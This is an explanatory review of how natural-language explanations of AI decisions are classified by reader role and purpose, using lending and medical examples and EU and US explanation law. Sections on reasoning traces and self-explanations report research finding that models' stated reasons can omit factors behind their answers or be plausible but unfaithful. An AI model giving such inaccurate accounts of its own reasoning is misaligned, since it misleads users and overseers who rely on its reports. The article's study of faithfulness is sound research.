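# Classifying natural-language explanations from AI systems by audience and objective

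## What natural-language explanations are and how they are classified

A natural-language explanation is a text, usually written by a large language model, that gives a particular reader the reasons for a particular output of an AI system. Such explanations are part of explainable AI (XAI), the research field that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Lending is one of the field's standard examples.

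Suppose a bank's model recommends refusing a loan application. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019), a paper from IBM Research, uses a similar lending case to distinguish the people involved by what they want to know. The applicant wants the main reasons for the refusal and a few things to change before applying again. The loan officer wants to check that the recommendation is justified, for example by looking at how the bank treated similar customers. A developer wants to know where the model is more or less confident in order to improve it. A regulator or auditor wants to know whether the system as a whole complies with the law.

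IBM matched each reader with a different algorithm. For the refused applicant, Arya and colleagues chose a method that finds which features of the applicant's profile were enough to produce the refusal, and which features had to be absent for it to stand. For the loan officer, they chose one that retrieves similar customers. *AI Explainability 360* (2021), a follow-up on the same toolkit, describes a web demonstration in which a data scientist, a loan officer and a bank customer each get a different kind of explanation. Language models can serve different readers with less work, by writing a different text for each one from the same evidence about the decision.

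### What counts as a natural-language explanation

*A Taxonomy for Design and Evaluation of Prompt-Based Natural Language Explanations* (Nejadgholi, Omidyeganeh and colleagues, 2025) provides the central classification in this subject. It defines natural-language explanations as texts that convey a qualitative understanding of how the parts of an input influence a model's prediction, together with context that matters to a specific user or to the task. In the loan case, the parts of the input are facts such as income, existing debt and years in the current job. Most of this wording comes from a 2016 paper by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, whose definition also covers pictures and doesn't mention a reader. The 2025 definition is limited to text and adds the context, including what matters to the specific user reading the explanation.

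That addition separates a natural-language explanation from a feature attribution, which is a set of numbers showing how much each input pushed the output up or down. SHAP is a common method for computing these numbers. For the refused loan, an attribution might put a large negative weight on the ratio of debt to income and a small positive one on job tenure. The numbers are the same for every reader, and they don't explain what a debt ratio is or whether the applicant could do anything about it. Cambria, Malandri and colleagues (2023), in *A survey on XAI and natural language explanations*, make the related complaint that a list of important features does not answer the question "why".

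Cambria and colleagues also illustrate how much the reader matters. In an imaginary dialogue, a user asks a system that sorts job advertisements why it ignored the word "senior", and learns that the word is "too general". When the user asks what that means for a data scientist, the answer is that the word's score in the training data is far from the scores of the other terms. For the system's developer, the answer is that "senior" is on the list of words that the software discards. All three answers concern the same fact about the system, but only the developer's version shows how to fix it.

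The definition also excludes raw reasoning text, the intermediate writing that many current models produce before they answer. It often reads like an explanation, so the exclusion needs a reason. Nejadgholi and colleagues give a short one: reasoning traces do not centre on communication with the user. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, go further. A language model adds one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, and each step begins afresh from the text so far. If *S*ₖ is the text after *k* steps and *M* is the model, then

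*S*ₖ₊₁ = *S*ₖ ⊕ *M*(*S*ₖ),

where ⊕ means "append". Nothing else survives from one step to the next, so the text serves the model as working memory.

Levy and colleagues compare a model's reasoning text to the numbers stored by a program that computes Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each number depends on all the earlier ones. To reach 42, the program computes 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14. It needs those numbers, but hardly anyone would say they explain how it got 42, because the list doesn't include the rule for combining them. Another program could work just as well by adding 10 to every number it stores, writing 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and 52, and subtracting 10 at the end. A reader who took those for the actual Catalan numbers would be wrong about every one. The analogy proves only that useful working text *can* mislead readers. As evidence that it does, Levy and colleagues cite earlier experiments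 in which models' reasoning text omitted factors that had affected their answers.

Reasoning text is also hard to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) recruited 100 people in four groups of 25. Each group saw five questions with their answers and one type of accompanying text. On a five-point scale, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I understood the reasoning followed by the model" at an average of 3.46 for raw traces from the model DeepSeek R1, 4.55 for summaries of those traces and 4.27 for explanations that another model wrote from them afterwards. Raw traces also scored 4.65 for mental demand, while the summaries and explanations scored below 3. Yet when the researchers used the texts to train four smaller models, raw traces gave the best accuracy in three of them. The groups were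 small, and the significance tests compared raw traces only with a fourth type of text, correct traces generated by an algorithm. Participants also judged how the text read, not whether it accurately reflected the model's reasoning. Still, the result supports treating the explanation as a separate piece of writing from the reasoning trace.

### From a decision to a text

An explanation starts with a decision by the system being explained. Someone may then gather evidence about that decision, such as a feature attribution, similar past cases, or the results of rerunning the system with one input changed. A designer puts the decision, any evidence, and instructions about the reader into a prompt. The model that receives the prompt, called the explainer, writes the text.

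The evidence is optional but important. An explainer that has only the application form and the word "refused" can write about why banks usually refuse loans, which may be sensible but wrong about this bank's model. Evidence gives the explainer something specific to report, though the explainer may still report it badly. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) points to systems such as Explingo and Contextual-SHAP, which turn predictions and attributions into prose, and warns that language models can add unsupported claims or confuse attribution with causation. In the loan case, "your debt ratio lowered your score" could become "pay off your debt and you will get the loan", which no attribution supports.

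A credit-scoring model typically outputs only a number, so the bank needs a separate explainer. A language model can explain its own output, and the result is called a self-explanation. The two kinds of explanation can fail in different ways. A reviewer can compare a separate explainer's text with the evidence in its prompt, but a self-explanation often comes with no such evidence. Its value then depends on whether the model has any reliable information about how it reached its answer.

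Researchers disagree about whether a language model's explanation of its own decision reflects how it made that decision. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that a model produces its explanation by the same process as its prediction and has no access to information about that process. They add that asking for an explanation may change the decision. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, and had other models predict each model's answer to the second case from its answer to the first. Reading the model's own explanation improved these predictions more than reading explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even stronger models. Mayne and colleagues infer that models have some privileged access to themselves, although 5–15%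 of the self-explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such access in two fairly small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The experiment trained each model on data about its own behaviour and on data about the other's, and neither predicted itself better than the other model did after the same training. This result and that of Mayne and colleagues can both be right, because this experiment tested trained predictions and theirs tested written explanations. The two results leave open whether a model's account of itself contains anything that a well-informed outsider could not supply.

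### Five terms from explainable AI

Three of the terms describe how someone obtains an explanation. A *post-hoc* explanation comes after the decision and leaves the system unchanged. A *local* explanation concerns one case ("why did the bank refuse this application?"), whereas a *global* one describes the system's behaviour in general. A *model-agnostic* method needs only the system's inputs and outputs. SHAP is post-hoc, local and model-agnostic, and so is a language model that receives the loan form, the decision and a request to explain it.

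The other two terms describe quality. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the output. *Plausibility* is how reasonable the explanation seems to its reader. Suppose the bank's model refused the customer mainly because of a postcode, but the letter gives a short credit history as the reason. A customer who does have a short credit history would find the letter plausible, even though it is unfaithful. A letter that named the postcode would be faithful, but many readers would find it absurd. Nejadgholi and colleagues acknowledge that explanations from prompted language models tend to favour plausibility over strict faithfulness.

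### Where the 2025 classification came from

Nejadgholi and colleagues at the National Research Council Canada developed their classification by revising an existing scheme for XAI methods, rather than by collecting explanations and sorting them into types. They did the work on behalf of the Canadian AI Safety Institute and presented it at a workshop on technical AI governance at ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference.

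That scheme comes from Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They reviewed more than 70 surveys published up to early 2021, described over 50 of them in detail, and merged their overlapping vocabularies into one tree. Its top level follows the steps of building an explanation system, which are to define the problem, choose the properties of the "explanator" (the component that produces explanations), and then choose the metrics. They say that a designer should begin with the requirements of the use case, but they leave the analysis of use cases, including the recipient's background, outside their scope. A bank could learn from the tree that SHAP is local and model-agnostic, but little about whether a refused applicant can use a list of weights.

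Cambria and colleagues reviewed 70 XAI papers from 2006 to 2021 and concluded that only a handful considered natural language for reaching end users or could generate it. Most of the work they describe named no audience, which in practice nearly always meant a technical one. Their roadmap for choosing among explanation systems has three layers: context definition, explanation generation and message generation. "Explanation goal" and "audience" are both part of the context layer.

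The 2025 scheme's main additions to Schwalbe and Finzel are the audience and the objective (which the 2025 paper calls the "explanation goal"), but Cambria and colleagues had already listed both. The change is mostly in what the objective means. In the 2023 roadmap, it is what to explain: the whole model, a single outcome or the internal mechanism. The 2025 classification uses it for what the reader should gain, whether an understanding of the system, knowledge about the task or the ability to catch the system's errors. That is an improvement for someone writing a prompt, since the prompt has to specify what the language model's text is for.

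The authors revised the older tree through a series of reviews with other participants, including a researcher in explainable AI, several model developers, a technical manager and an organisational decision-maker. Together they identified which parts suited prompted explanations and which needed changing. The paper does not report how many people took part or how closely they agreed, and the participants it lists include no auditor and nobody in the position of the refused applicant. Consensus among people who build and manage AI systems is a reasonable way to draft a scheme, but it is weak evidence that the scheme captures what other readers need.

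### The components and their scope

The group dropped several branches of the older tree, leaving thirteen subcategories. It removed mathematical constraints such as linearity because they matter less for prose than for rules or equations. It removed portability (how far a method depends on the system's internals) and locality because the new scheme fixes both in advance. It also removed the branch on the interpretability of the system being explained, reasoning that prompted explanations typically come after the decision.

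| Component | Subcategory | What the designer or evaluator specifies |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Task type | Classification, regression, clustering, generation and so on |
| | Data type | Structured (tables) or unstructured (text, images, graphs) |
| | Audience | The reader's role, from creator to examiner |
| | Objective | Understanding the system, informing about the task, or detecting errors |
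| Generation and presentation | Model type | The language or vision-language model that writes the text |
| | Input | The prompt and any supporting material |
| | Interactivity | Whether the reader can refine the explanation through dialogue |
| | Output type | Examples, counterfactuals or a structured narrative |
| | Presentation form | Plain text, visuals or interactive widgets |
| Evaluation | Content properties | Six qualities, among them correctness and completeness |
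| | Presentation properties | Four qualities, among them compactness |
| | User-centred properties | Five qualities, among them actionability |
| | Evaluation setting | Automatic measures, people on simplified tasks, or real users on the real task |

The rows of the table are prompts for a decision, but they do not link any audience to an output type or any objective to the qualities that matter most for it. Nejadgholi and colleagues offer the scheme as a practical checklist and leave its validation to future experiments.

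They limit it to explanations that are prompt-based, post-hoc, model-agnostic and local. The restriction to local explanations excludes the auditor's original question. Explaining one refused application cannot show whether a bank treats groups of applicants differently, because that requires comparing many applications. The classification includes examiners as an audience, but in the paper's worked example the examiner asks whether one decision followed policy. Arya and colleagues had recommended global methods for the bank executive, who, like the auditor, cares about overall behaviour.

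The restriction to prompting excludes explainers that developers have fine-tuned or otherwise trained for the job. Schwalbe and Finzel describe an early one, a 2016 system by Hendricks and colleagues in which a text generator, trained alongside an image classifier, wrote justifications using the classifier's intermediate features. The 2025 scope would also exclude this system for using model internals, along with methods that trace relevance backwards through a network's layers. An organisation can set up the remaining kind of explainer without access to the system's internals, which makes it cheap, but any check on faithfulness also has to work without that access.

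The paper's own example does not fit neatly within these limits. A single prompt instructs gpt-4o to decide whether an aerial photograph shows a traffic anomaly and to explain the decision, and the model replies that a bus is blocking a roundabout. The same model makes and explains the decision, so the text is a self-explanation, although the stated scope excludes self-explaining models and the joint production of prediction and explanation. The explanation follows the decision in the reply, but the instruction to explain was already in the prompt when the model decided. If Herrewijnen and colleagues are right that such an instruction can affect the decision, the explanation is not cleanly post-hoc. The table has a row for the model that writes the explanation but none for whether that model also made the decision, so a designer has to record this separately.

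## Identifying who will receive the explanation

The audience categories in the 2025 classification come from *Interpretable to Whom?* by Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), a workshop paper on machine-learning systems in general. It argues that whether a system is interpretable depends on who is trying to interpret it. Tomsett and colleagues developed six roles, which they call a first draft, by discussing scenarios such as online advertising, bail hearings and loan applications, and by building on earlier papers.

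### Six roles

The model separates explanations, which give the cause of a particular output, from transparency, which is information about the system's internal workings and its training data. The table combines the paper's loan scenario with its account of what each role needs.

| Role | In a loan application | What this person wants | Explanations of outputs | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
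| Creator | The lender's developers, or an outside supplier | To improve accuracy, safety or fairness | Needed | Needed |
| Operator | Customer-facing staff | To enter the right data and pass on useful information | Needed | Sometimes, to make good queries |
| Executor | Senior staff who decide how to act on a score | To make good decisions | Needed | Rarely, unless also an operator |
| Decision subject | The applicant | To know the reasons, and perhaps challenge or change the decision | Needed | Sometimes |
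| Data subject | Earlier applicants and others whose data trained the model | Privacy, and knowledge of how their data affects other people | Not needed | Needed |
| Examiner | Staff of a regulator or ombudsman | To test, audit or investigate the system | Needed | Needed |

The employee who talks to the applicant is only an operator here, because more senior people have already decided what happens at each score. A loan officer who can overrule the model would be an executor. Both might have the same job title, so a designer has to ask what each person is allowed to decide.

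The company that owns the system decides how much each role can see. Tomsett and colleagues give the example of a company that shares information about the model's workings only with the model's creators, to protect intellectual property. The company could also withhold explanations based on similar past cases from certain roles, because those cases may reveal other people's personal data. A loan officer could then compare an application with those of earlier customers, while the applicant would get an explanation that doesn't mention other customers.

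Examiners such as auditors often review a decision long after it was made. The explanation they receive should be identical to the one people received at the time, and any "what-if" test should run on the system as it was then. Tomsett and colleagues warn that this could be expensive for models that keep updating. When a language model writes the explanations, the same prompt can also produce different wording on different days. The simple remedy is to store every explanation that goes out, along with the prompt and the evidence behind it.

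### Overlapping and disputed roles

One person can hold several roles at once. A driver using a route planner on a phone is its operator, executor and decision subject. Roles can also appear later. For example, if a defendant appeals against a bail decision, the defence lawyers who scrutinise it become examiners.

Roles are harder to assign in the paper's medical scenario. A doctor enters a patient's data into a system that suggests a diagnosis or possible treatments, and then discusses the options with the patient. The doctor is clearly the operator and the patient clearly the decision subject, but the authors disagreed about who the executor was. The doctor chooses which treatments to propose based on the system's advice, and a medical regulator would hold the doctor responsible, but the patient makes the final decision. If the patient is a child or cannot make the decision, a parent or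 other representative may be the executor instead.

Who receives an explanation affects what it should contain. A doctor deciding whether to propose a treatment needs to know which findings led the system to recommend it. A terminally ill patient deciding whether to accept the treatment may care more about the trade-off between extra months of life and their quality. Tomsett and colleagues ultimately listed both as executors, which seems right provided the designer writes a separate explanation for each.

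### The missing decision subject

Nejadgholi and colleagues credit their audience list to the 2018 paper but include only five roles: creator, operator, executor, decision subject and examiner. They describe decision subjects as "agents whose data is used in the training of the model", who commonly want to know how the system uses their data. The 2018 paper uses that definition for *data subjects* and defines a decision subject as someone affected by a decision, whether or not the model was trained on that person's data.

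The new list therefore pairs the name of one role with the description of another. Nejadgholi and colleagues give no reason for the change, so it is probably a mistake. Their worked example would not have revealed it, because it covers a drone system's operator, developers, field agents and auditors but not the people the drone's camera picks out. One of the paper's sample anomalies is a bus travelling on a bike path, but the paper does not consider the bus driver as a reader of the explanation.

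A designer who took this mistaken description literally would tell the refused loan applicant how the bank uses training data, when the applicant had asked why the bank said no. A first-time applicant may have no data in the training set. The description also fits poorly with the classification's scope, which is limited to explanations of single outputs. In the 2018 model, data subjects do not normally see outputs, so only transparency helps them. Explanations of single outputs therefore mostly cannot help the data subjects whom the 2025 list describes, though they can help readers like the applicant, whom it omits.

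Designers should use all six roles with their 2018 definitions, rather than correct the description of the decision subject and leave out data subjects because they need a different kind of document. People whose data trained a model do ask about that data, and some ask for its deletion. Tomsett and colleagues point out that deleting data may not change a neural network until someone retrains it, whereas a method that looks up stored examples directly will change at once. Keeping data subjects on the list reminds designers that these questions need answers about the training data, which an explanation of a single decision won't provide.

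"Data subject" has a different meaning in EU data protection law, where it covers anyone whose personal data an organisation processes, including an applicant being scored by an AI system. A refused applicant is therefore a data subject in law but a decision subject in the 2018 model. Anyone writing a specification for both lawyers and engineers should state which meaning they intend.

### What a role leaves out

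Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beyond Expertise and Roles* that role-based schemes mix up a person's position with what that person knows, and then infer the person's needs from the combination. They give the example of a doctor and a patient, who are both "executors" because they make decisions informed by the model, but whose medical knowledge differs so much that they probably need different explanations. People with different knowledge can also have similar needs. An auditor may want the same detailed view of individual cases as a developer, while knowing much less about machine learning.

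This objection applies only partly to the 2018 paper, which defines roles by people's relation to the system and allows for medical professionals among the creators. It applies more to the 2025 version. Nejadgholi and colleagues say that executors may accept or even prefer specialist jargon, which is plausible for a field commander or a consultant but wrong for most patients.

Suresh and colleagues instead describe people's knowledge and needs separately. They divide knowledge into three types: *formal* (from study), *instrumental* (from using tools) and *personal* (from experience). Someone may have any of these types in any of three contexts: machine learning, the subject of the data, and the "milieu", meaning the physical and social surroundings. For example, an applicant refused by a bank may know no statistics but know better than anyone there that a debt on file was repaid last year.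 A scale from novice to expert would place this applicant at the bottom, so a designer using it might never think to ask the applicant for a correction.

The needs of people who receive explanations have three levels. The top level has two broad goals, understanding the model and trusting it. The middle level has seven objectives, including improving the model, justifying an action to someone else and contesting a decision. The lowest level has five tasks, such as judging whether a particular prediction is reliable. One task can serve several objectives. For example, a doctor may check a prediction's reliability before following it, and a patient's lawyer may do the same to dispute it. No objective belongs to a single role either, since activists, lawyers and judges may all want to contest a decision about somebody else.

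Suresh and colleagues would call an explanation of a loan decision incomplete if it left out the social background, such as redlining (the practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods, often on racial lines) or the difficulty former offenders have in finding work. Most designers will not want to go that far. This background could be very useful to a regulator looking for discrimination, but it is riskier in a letter to an applicant, because a language model can easily write a convincing paragraph about redlining without any evidence that it affected the decision.

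Evidence for this framework is also limited. Suresh and colleagues used it to code 58 papers about interpretability tools and their users, and found that it could describe all of them consistently and in more detail than the older categories. This shows that the vocabulary fits the research literature, but does not show that designers who use it write better explanations.

*Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) draws on interviews with 22 people at 20 companies and sorts the roles they described into model builders, breakers and consumers. The interviewees treated interpretability as something colleagues negotiate while planning, building and deploying a model, which is a reason to let the people who will read an explanation comment on a draft. The study is less helpful on who those readers are, because 17 of the 22 interviewees were data scientists or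 machine-learning engineers, the researchers found them through industry contacts, and no one took part as a customer who had been turned down.

A designer needs to record a recipient's role separately from their knowledge. Suppose a bank refuses a data scientist's loan application. She could follow a technical explanation, but her training neither entitles her to see the bank's source code nor reduces her rights as an applicant. Her role determines what she may see and what the bank must tell her, while her knowledge determines which words she will understand.

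### A procedure for recording the audience

The full scheme in Suresh and colleagues has nine combinations of knowledge and context, in addition to needs, which is a lot to fill in for every reader. Four fields cover most of what a prompt writer has to know about the reader.

1. *Role.* Go through all six roles and name the actual people in each. List every role that a person holds. If two people could be the executor, write down who proposes the decision, who can refuse it and who answers for it afterwards.
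2. *Expertise.* Note what the reader knows about machine learning, about the subject and about their own case. These can point in different directions, so one rating from "low" to "high" won't do.
3. *Time available.* Note when the explanation arrives and how long the reader has before acting. In the drone example, Nejadgholi and colleagues give field agents a concise summary with recommended next steps, because they must act quickly, while auditors get traceable reasoning and documentation.
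4. *Power to act.* List what the reader can actually do next, such as override the system, correct a record, appeal, or retrain the model. An explanation that recommends something outside this list is useless to that reader.

For the medical scenario, the record might look like this:

| | Doctor | Patient | Investigator at a medical regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Operator and executor | Decision subject and executor | Examiner |
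| Expertise | Medicine and clinical software; little machine learning | Own symptoms, history and preferences | Medicine and professional rules |
| Time available | A few minutes in a consultation | Days, perhaps with relatives | Weeks, after the event |
| Power to act | Reject the suggestion or order more tests | Refuse treatment or seek a second opinion | Question the doctor and request records |

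The entries are guesses until somebody checks them with doctors and patients. They also go out of date. Suresh and colleagues note that people's needs change as they get used to a system, even if their role stays the same. A doctor in the first week may want to know what the system is bad at, and a year later only what is unusual about today's case.

Sometimes the designer can't know the individual reader. For example, a bank sends refusal letters to thousands of people, including accountants and people who have never borrowed before. It is safer to write for someone with no technical knowledge and offer more detail on request, because a new borrower may learn nothing from a technical letter, while an accountant loses only a minute by reading a plain one.

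The record is also where to state the explanation's purpose, and it supplies the prompt's description of the reader. Neither the 2018 nor the 2021 paper tests whether keeping a record improves the explanations that readers receive. But keeping one takes only a few minutes, and it would have revealed both that the decision subject had been left out and that a patient was getting an explanation in a consultant's jargon.

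### When audiences want incompatible things

A bank often cannot satisfy one reader of an explanation without affecting the others. Tomsett and colleagues note that the goals of decision subjects can clash with those of executors and creators. Someone browsing a website may want to hide personal data from advertisers, while the site earns more from visitors whose data it can sell. In a military scenario from the same paper, a person the recognition system has identified as a target would like to know how to avoid detection.

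In lending, the dispute is over whether explanations help applicants game the model. An applicant wants to know what would lower their risk score, but the lender worries that applicants who know this will change whatever the model measures without becoming more likely to repay. For example, an applicant told "with two fewer open credit accounts you would have qualified" has the information they wanted, but could close two accounts and qualify while being no more likely to repay.

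How serious the worry is depends on the feature. Paying off a large debt improves an applicant's score and probably their ability to repay, so the lender loses nothing by disclosing this. Closing two unused accounts, however, may improve the score without changing the risk. There is some merit in the objection that a lender shouldn't refuse people for reasons it would be embarrassed to disclose, but a lender may also withhold a feature because it could stop predicting repayment once people start adjusting it on purpose. A lender with this concern can still disclose the features that are hard to fake, and should have to defend each omission separately.

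A lender may say that fully explaining a score would reveal a valuable scoring method to competitors or expose other customers' data. These claims may be true, but they are also convenient for a lender that doesn't want its work checked, and the applicant can't tell whether they are true. An examiner has the expertise and authority to check, so one solution is to give the sensitive material to an examiner and a shorter explanation to the applicant. EU law now works roughly this way.

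### What the law requires for decision subjects

Tomsett and colleagues wrote in 2018 that a system's owners would ultimately decide how much to explain to each role. The law now limits the owners' choice of how much to explain to people affected by certain decisions.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Where a company relies on a contract or on consent to make such a decision, Article 22(3) lets the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long debated whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, and the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does.

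The case, C-203/22, began when a mobile operator refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her creditworthiness insufficient. When she asked how the agency had reached that result, it said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting" and withheld the rest, citing trade secrecy. The Vienna court handling the dispute saw clear signs that this account was wrong, because the information CK received showed her credit standing to be very good, while the actual profile had led to the refusal.

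An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought that CK should get her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the intervals that determined those values. The expert thought the agency should also give her a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this. Under the 2018 roles, this is information for an examiner.

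The Court of Justice set a standard closer to what a decision subject can use. A company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise, intelligible and easily accessible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. For a credit profile like CK's, the national court could find it sufficient to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual, and it is the information that a lender worried about gaming would least like to give.

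A company that claims some of the information is a trade secret or contains other people's personal data must now submit it to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice of the European Union also rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

The ruling requires the explanation to describe what the company actually did with the data. A letter written by a language model therefore fails both the legal and the technical test if it gives the wrong reasons, even if it is fluent and sensible.

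The GDPR rules on automated decisions can apply even when a member of a bank's staff makes the final decision. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice treated a credit score as a decision in itself where the lender draws strongly on it. The EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation when staff make a decision using an AI system's output. According to the current text, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk page *Article 86*, this right covers most of the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III, including those used for credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, in a way that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

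Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, interprets this in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) to mean that a person who can get an explanation under the GDPR does not get a second one under the AI Act. BEUC also argues that the reasoning in CK's case should guide the newer right, since both provisions refer to meaningful information or explanations and both exist so that people can use their other rights. It wants official guidelines that would make companies provide explanations without waiting for a request. Guidelines would help because Article 86 has no detailed instructions on how to comply, as the Austrian Ministry of Social Affairs notes in a manual for businesses (2025).

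The right in Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, when the AI Act became generally applicable according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). A few days before that date, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems. Its official text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) in the Official Journal of the European Union, delays the application of Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. The postponement does not cover Chapter IX, which contains Article 86.

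Article 86 may have little practical effect before December 2027. It applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among the postponed sections, so a lender can argue that no system yet counts as one. The amended Article 111 strengthens this argument by exempting operators of high-risk systems already on the market before Chapter III takes effect, unless the design changes significantly on or after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. On this reading, a bank that keeps its present model unchanged could stay outside Article 86 for years, though the text does not settle the point beyond doubt. For now, the GDPR gives an applicant in the EU a much firmer basis for seeking an explanation.

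US credit law is older and narrower. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses a consumer credit must send an adverse-action notice, normally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must either give the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, or citing internal policy, is not enough. The refusal triggers these duties whether a person or a model made the decision.

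The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons given to reflect the factors the lender actually considered, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is an acceptable reason, even though it does not tell the applicant how many more years at the same address would have been enough. The Court of Justice suggested that roughly this kind of information, about what would have changed the outcome, could satisfy the GDPR. A lender operating in both the US and the EU should therefore record the applicant's jurisdiction as well as their role, because a notice that satisfies Regulation B may not satisfy the GDPR.

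## Deciding what the explanation is for

A refused loan applicant may want to know how the bank's model reached its answer, whether the answer was right, or what to do next. Each question needs a different explanation, so knowing the reader's role is not enough to decide what to write. In *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, a survey from Ericsson Research, Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020) go further, treating an explanation's purpose as more basic than its audience and asking what the reader will do with the explanation.

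The 2025 classification offers three objectives: understanding the model, understanding the task, and detecting the model's errors. Nejadgholi and colleagues took these from *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022). Chen and colleagues wanted to know why experiments on explanations kept giving mixed results, so they examined what 32 papers that tested explanations on people had measured. Every quantitative measure of people's behaviour they knew of concerned one of the three objectives. The list is therefore based on what researchers have measured, and may leave out other things that readers want.

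### The three objectives

Let *x* be one case, such as a loan application. Three functions describe it:

- *f*(*x*) is the true answer, for example whether the applicant would repay.
- *g*(*x*) is the model's output, its prediction of whether the applicant would repay.
- *z*(*x*) is the error: 1 when *f*(*x*) and *g*(*x*) differ, and 0 when they agree.

Researchers can measure understanding by how often readers correctly guess the model's output, the right answer, and whether the model is wrong. Suppose the model refuses a loan to someone who would have repaid it. A reader who understands the model could have predicted the refusal, one who understands the task would judge that the person would repay, and one who can detect errors would recognise the refusal as a mistake.

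Judging whether the model's answer is correct and identifying the correct answer are the same ability when there are only two possible answers and the reader can see the model's. If the model predicts that a borrower won't repay, anyone who knows this is wrong also knows that the borrower will repay. But if there are ten possible diagnoses, a doctor who knows that the model's choice is wrong still has nine left to consider.

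A prompt can easily produce an explanation that serves a different objective from the one intended. In the drone example, the question in the operator's prompt is why the behaviour *is* an anomaly, which concerns *f*. A good answer is that a bus across a roundabout blocks traffic. For developers, Nejadgholi and colleagues change the question to why the model *detects* the behaviour as an anomaly, which concerns *g*. A developer who used the operator's prompt would get a sensible explanation about traffic but learn nothing about the model.

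### Matching objectives to readers

Chen and colleagues assign objectives to decision-makers, decision subjects, developers and auditors. The table extends these assignments to all six audience roles. The operator's row follows Nejadgholi and colleagues, who expect operators to interpret outputs or detect failures.

| Role | Main objective | Typical question about a loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Creator | Detecting errors, in order to change the model | Which good applicants does it refuse? |
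| Operator | Understanding the model; detecting errors | Is this output odd because I entered something wrongly? |
| Executor | Understanding the task | Will this applicant repay? |
| Decision subject | Understanding the model; detecting errors | Why did it refuse me, and was that a mistake? |
| Data subject | None of the three | How did you use my records? |
| Examiner | Understanding the model and its errors, in order to compare them with the law | Does it wrongly refuse some groups more often? |

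Matching the audience to an objective is only a starting point. Chen and colleagues note that decision subjects differ: a patient mostly wants to know whether the disease is there (*f*), while a defendant or loan applicant cares more about the model, especially its errors, because they may want to appeal. An executor who sees a yes-or-no prediction also needs to detect errors, since that is the only way to outperform the model.

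### What an explanation of the model can teach

Chen and colleagues prove two theorems about explanations derived from *g* alone. Most standard methods, including SHAP and counterfactuals, produce such explanations because they use the model's behavior but not the true answers.

The first theorem covers a reader who sees the application and tries to guess the model's decision. Without an explanation, the reader has only the application and their own ideas, which contain no information specific to this model. An explanation derived from the model can improve the guess because it adds such information. Testing is needed to find out whether it improves a real person's guess.

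In practice the reader usually sees the decision, and there is nothing left to guess about *g*(*x*). The second theorem concerns what remains, the truth and the error. It states that the explanation cannot improve the reader's grasp of either beyond what the prediction already gives, unless the reader brings knowledge of the task. The argument runs as follows:

1. A reader who already knows the true answer can compare it with the prediction and see any error immediately. The explanation has nothing to add.
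2. A reader who doesn't know it has only the case, the prediction and an explanation that comes from the model.
3. The prediction is, by assumption, the best answer the model can give for this case. The explanation therefore can't contain spare information that would have led to a better one.
4. A reader with no knowledge of the task has nothing else to check the prediction against, so the best policy is to accept it.

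Chen and colleagues imagine an alien who knows no human language and receives a model's topic labels for news articles. Highlighting "basketball" can show the alien that this model connects that string of symbols with the sports label, but not what sport is or when the label is wrong. So on such tasks, a person and a model together cannot outperform both the person alone and the model alone unless the person has some relevant knowledge.

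The result assumes that the explanation comes only from *g*, the case is new to the model, and the reader processes information rationally. The theorems also concern one case at a time, whereas a developer who reads hundreds of explanations may gradually learn where a model fails. The theorems cover classification, and Chen and colleagues say that the ideas of a model's decision boundary and error need substantial further work for open-ended tasks such as writing a report.

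Even with a confidence score, which comes from the model, a reader can take 51% as a sign of a likely error only after learning that low scores go with more errors. Someone has to compare the model's answers with the true ones to establish that, so the useful information comes partly from *f*. Chen and colleagues recommend including such information in explanations, for example by reporting that the model is 90% accurate when it relies on a particular word.

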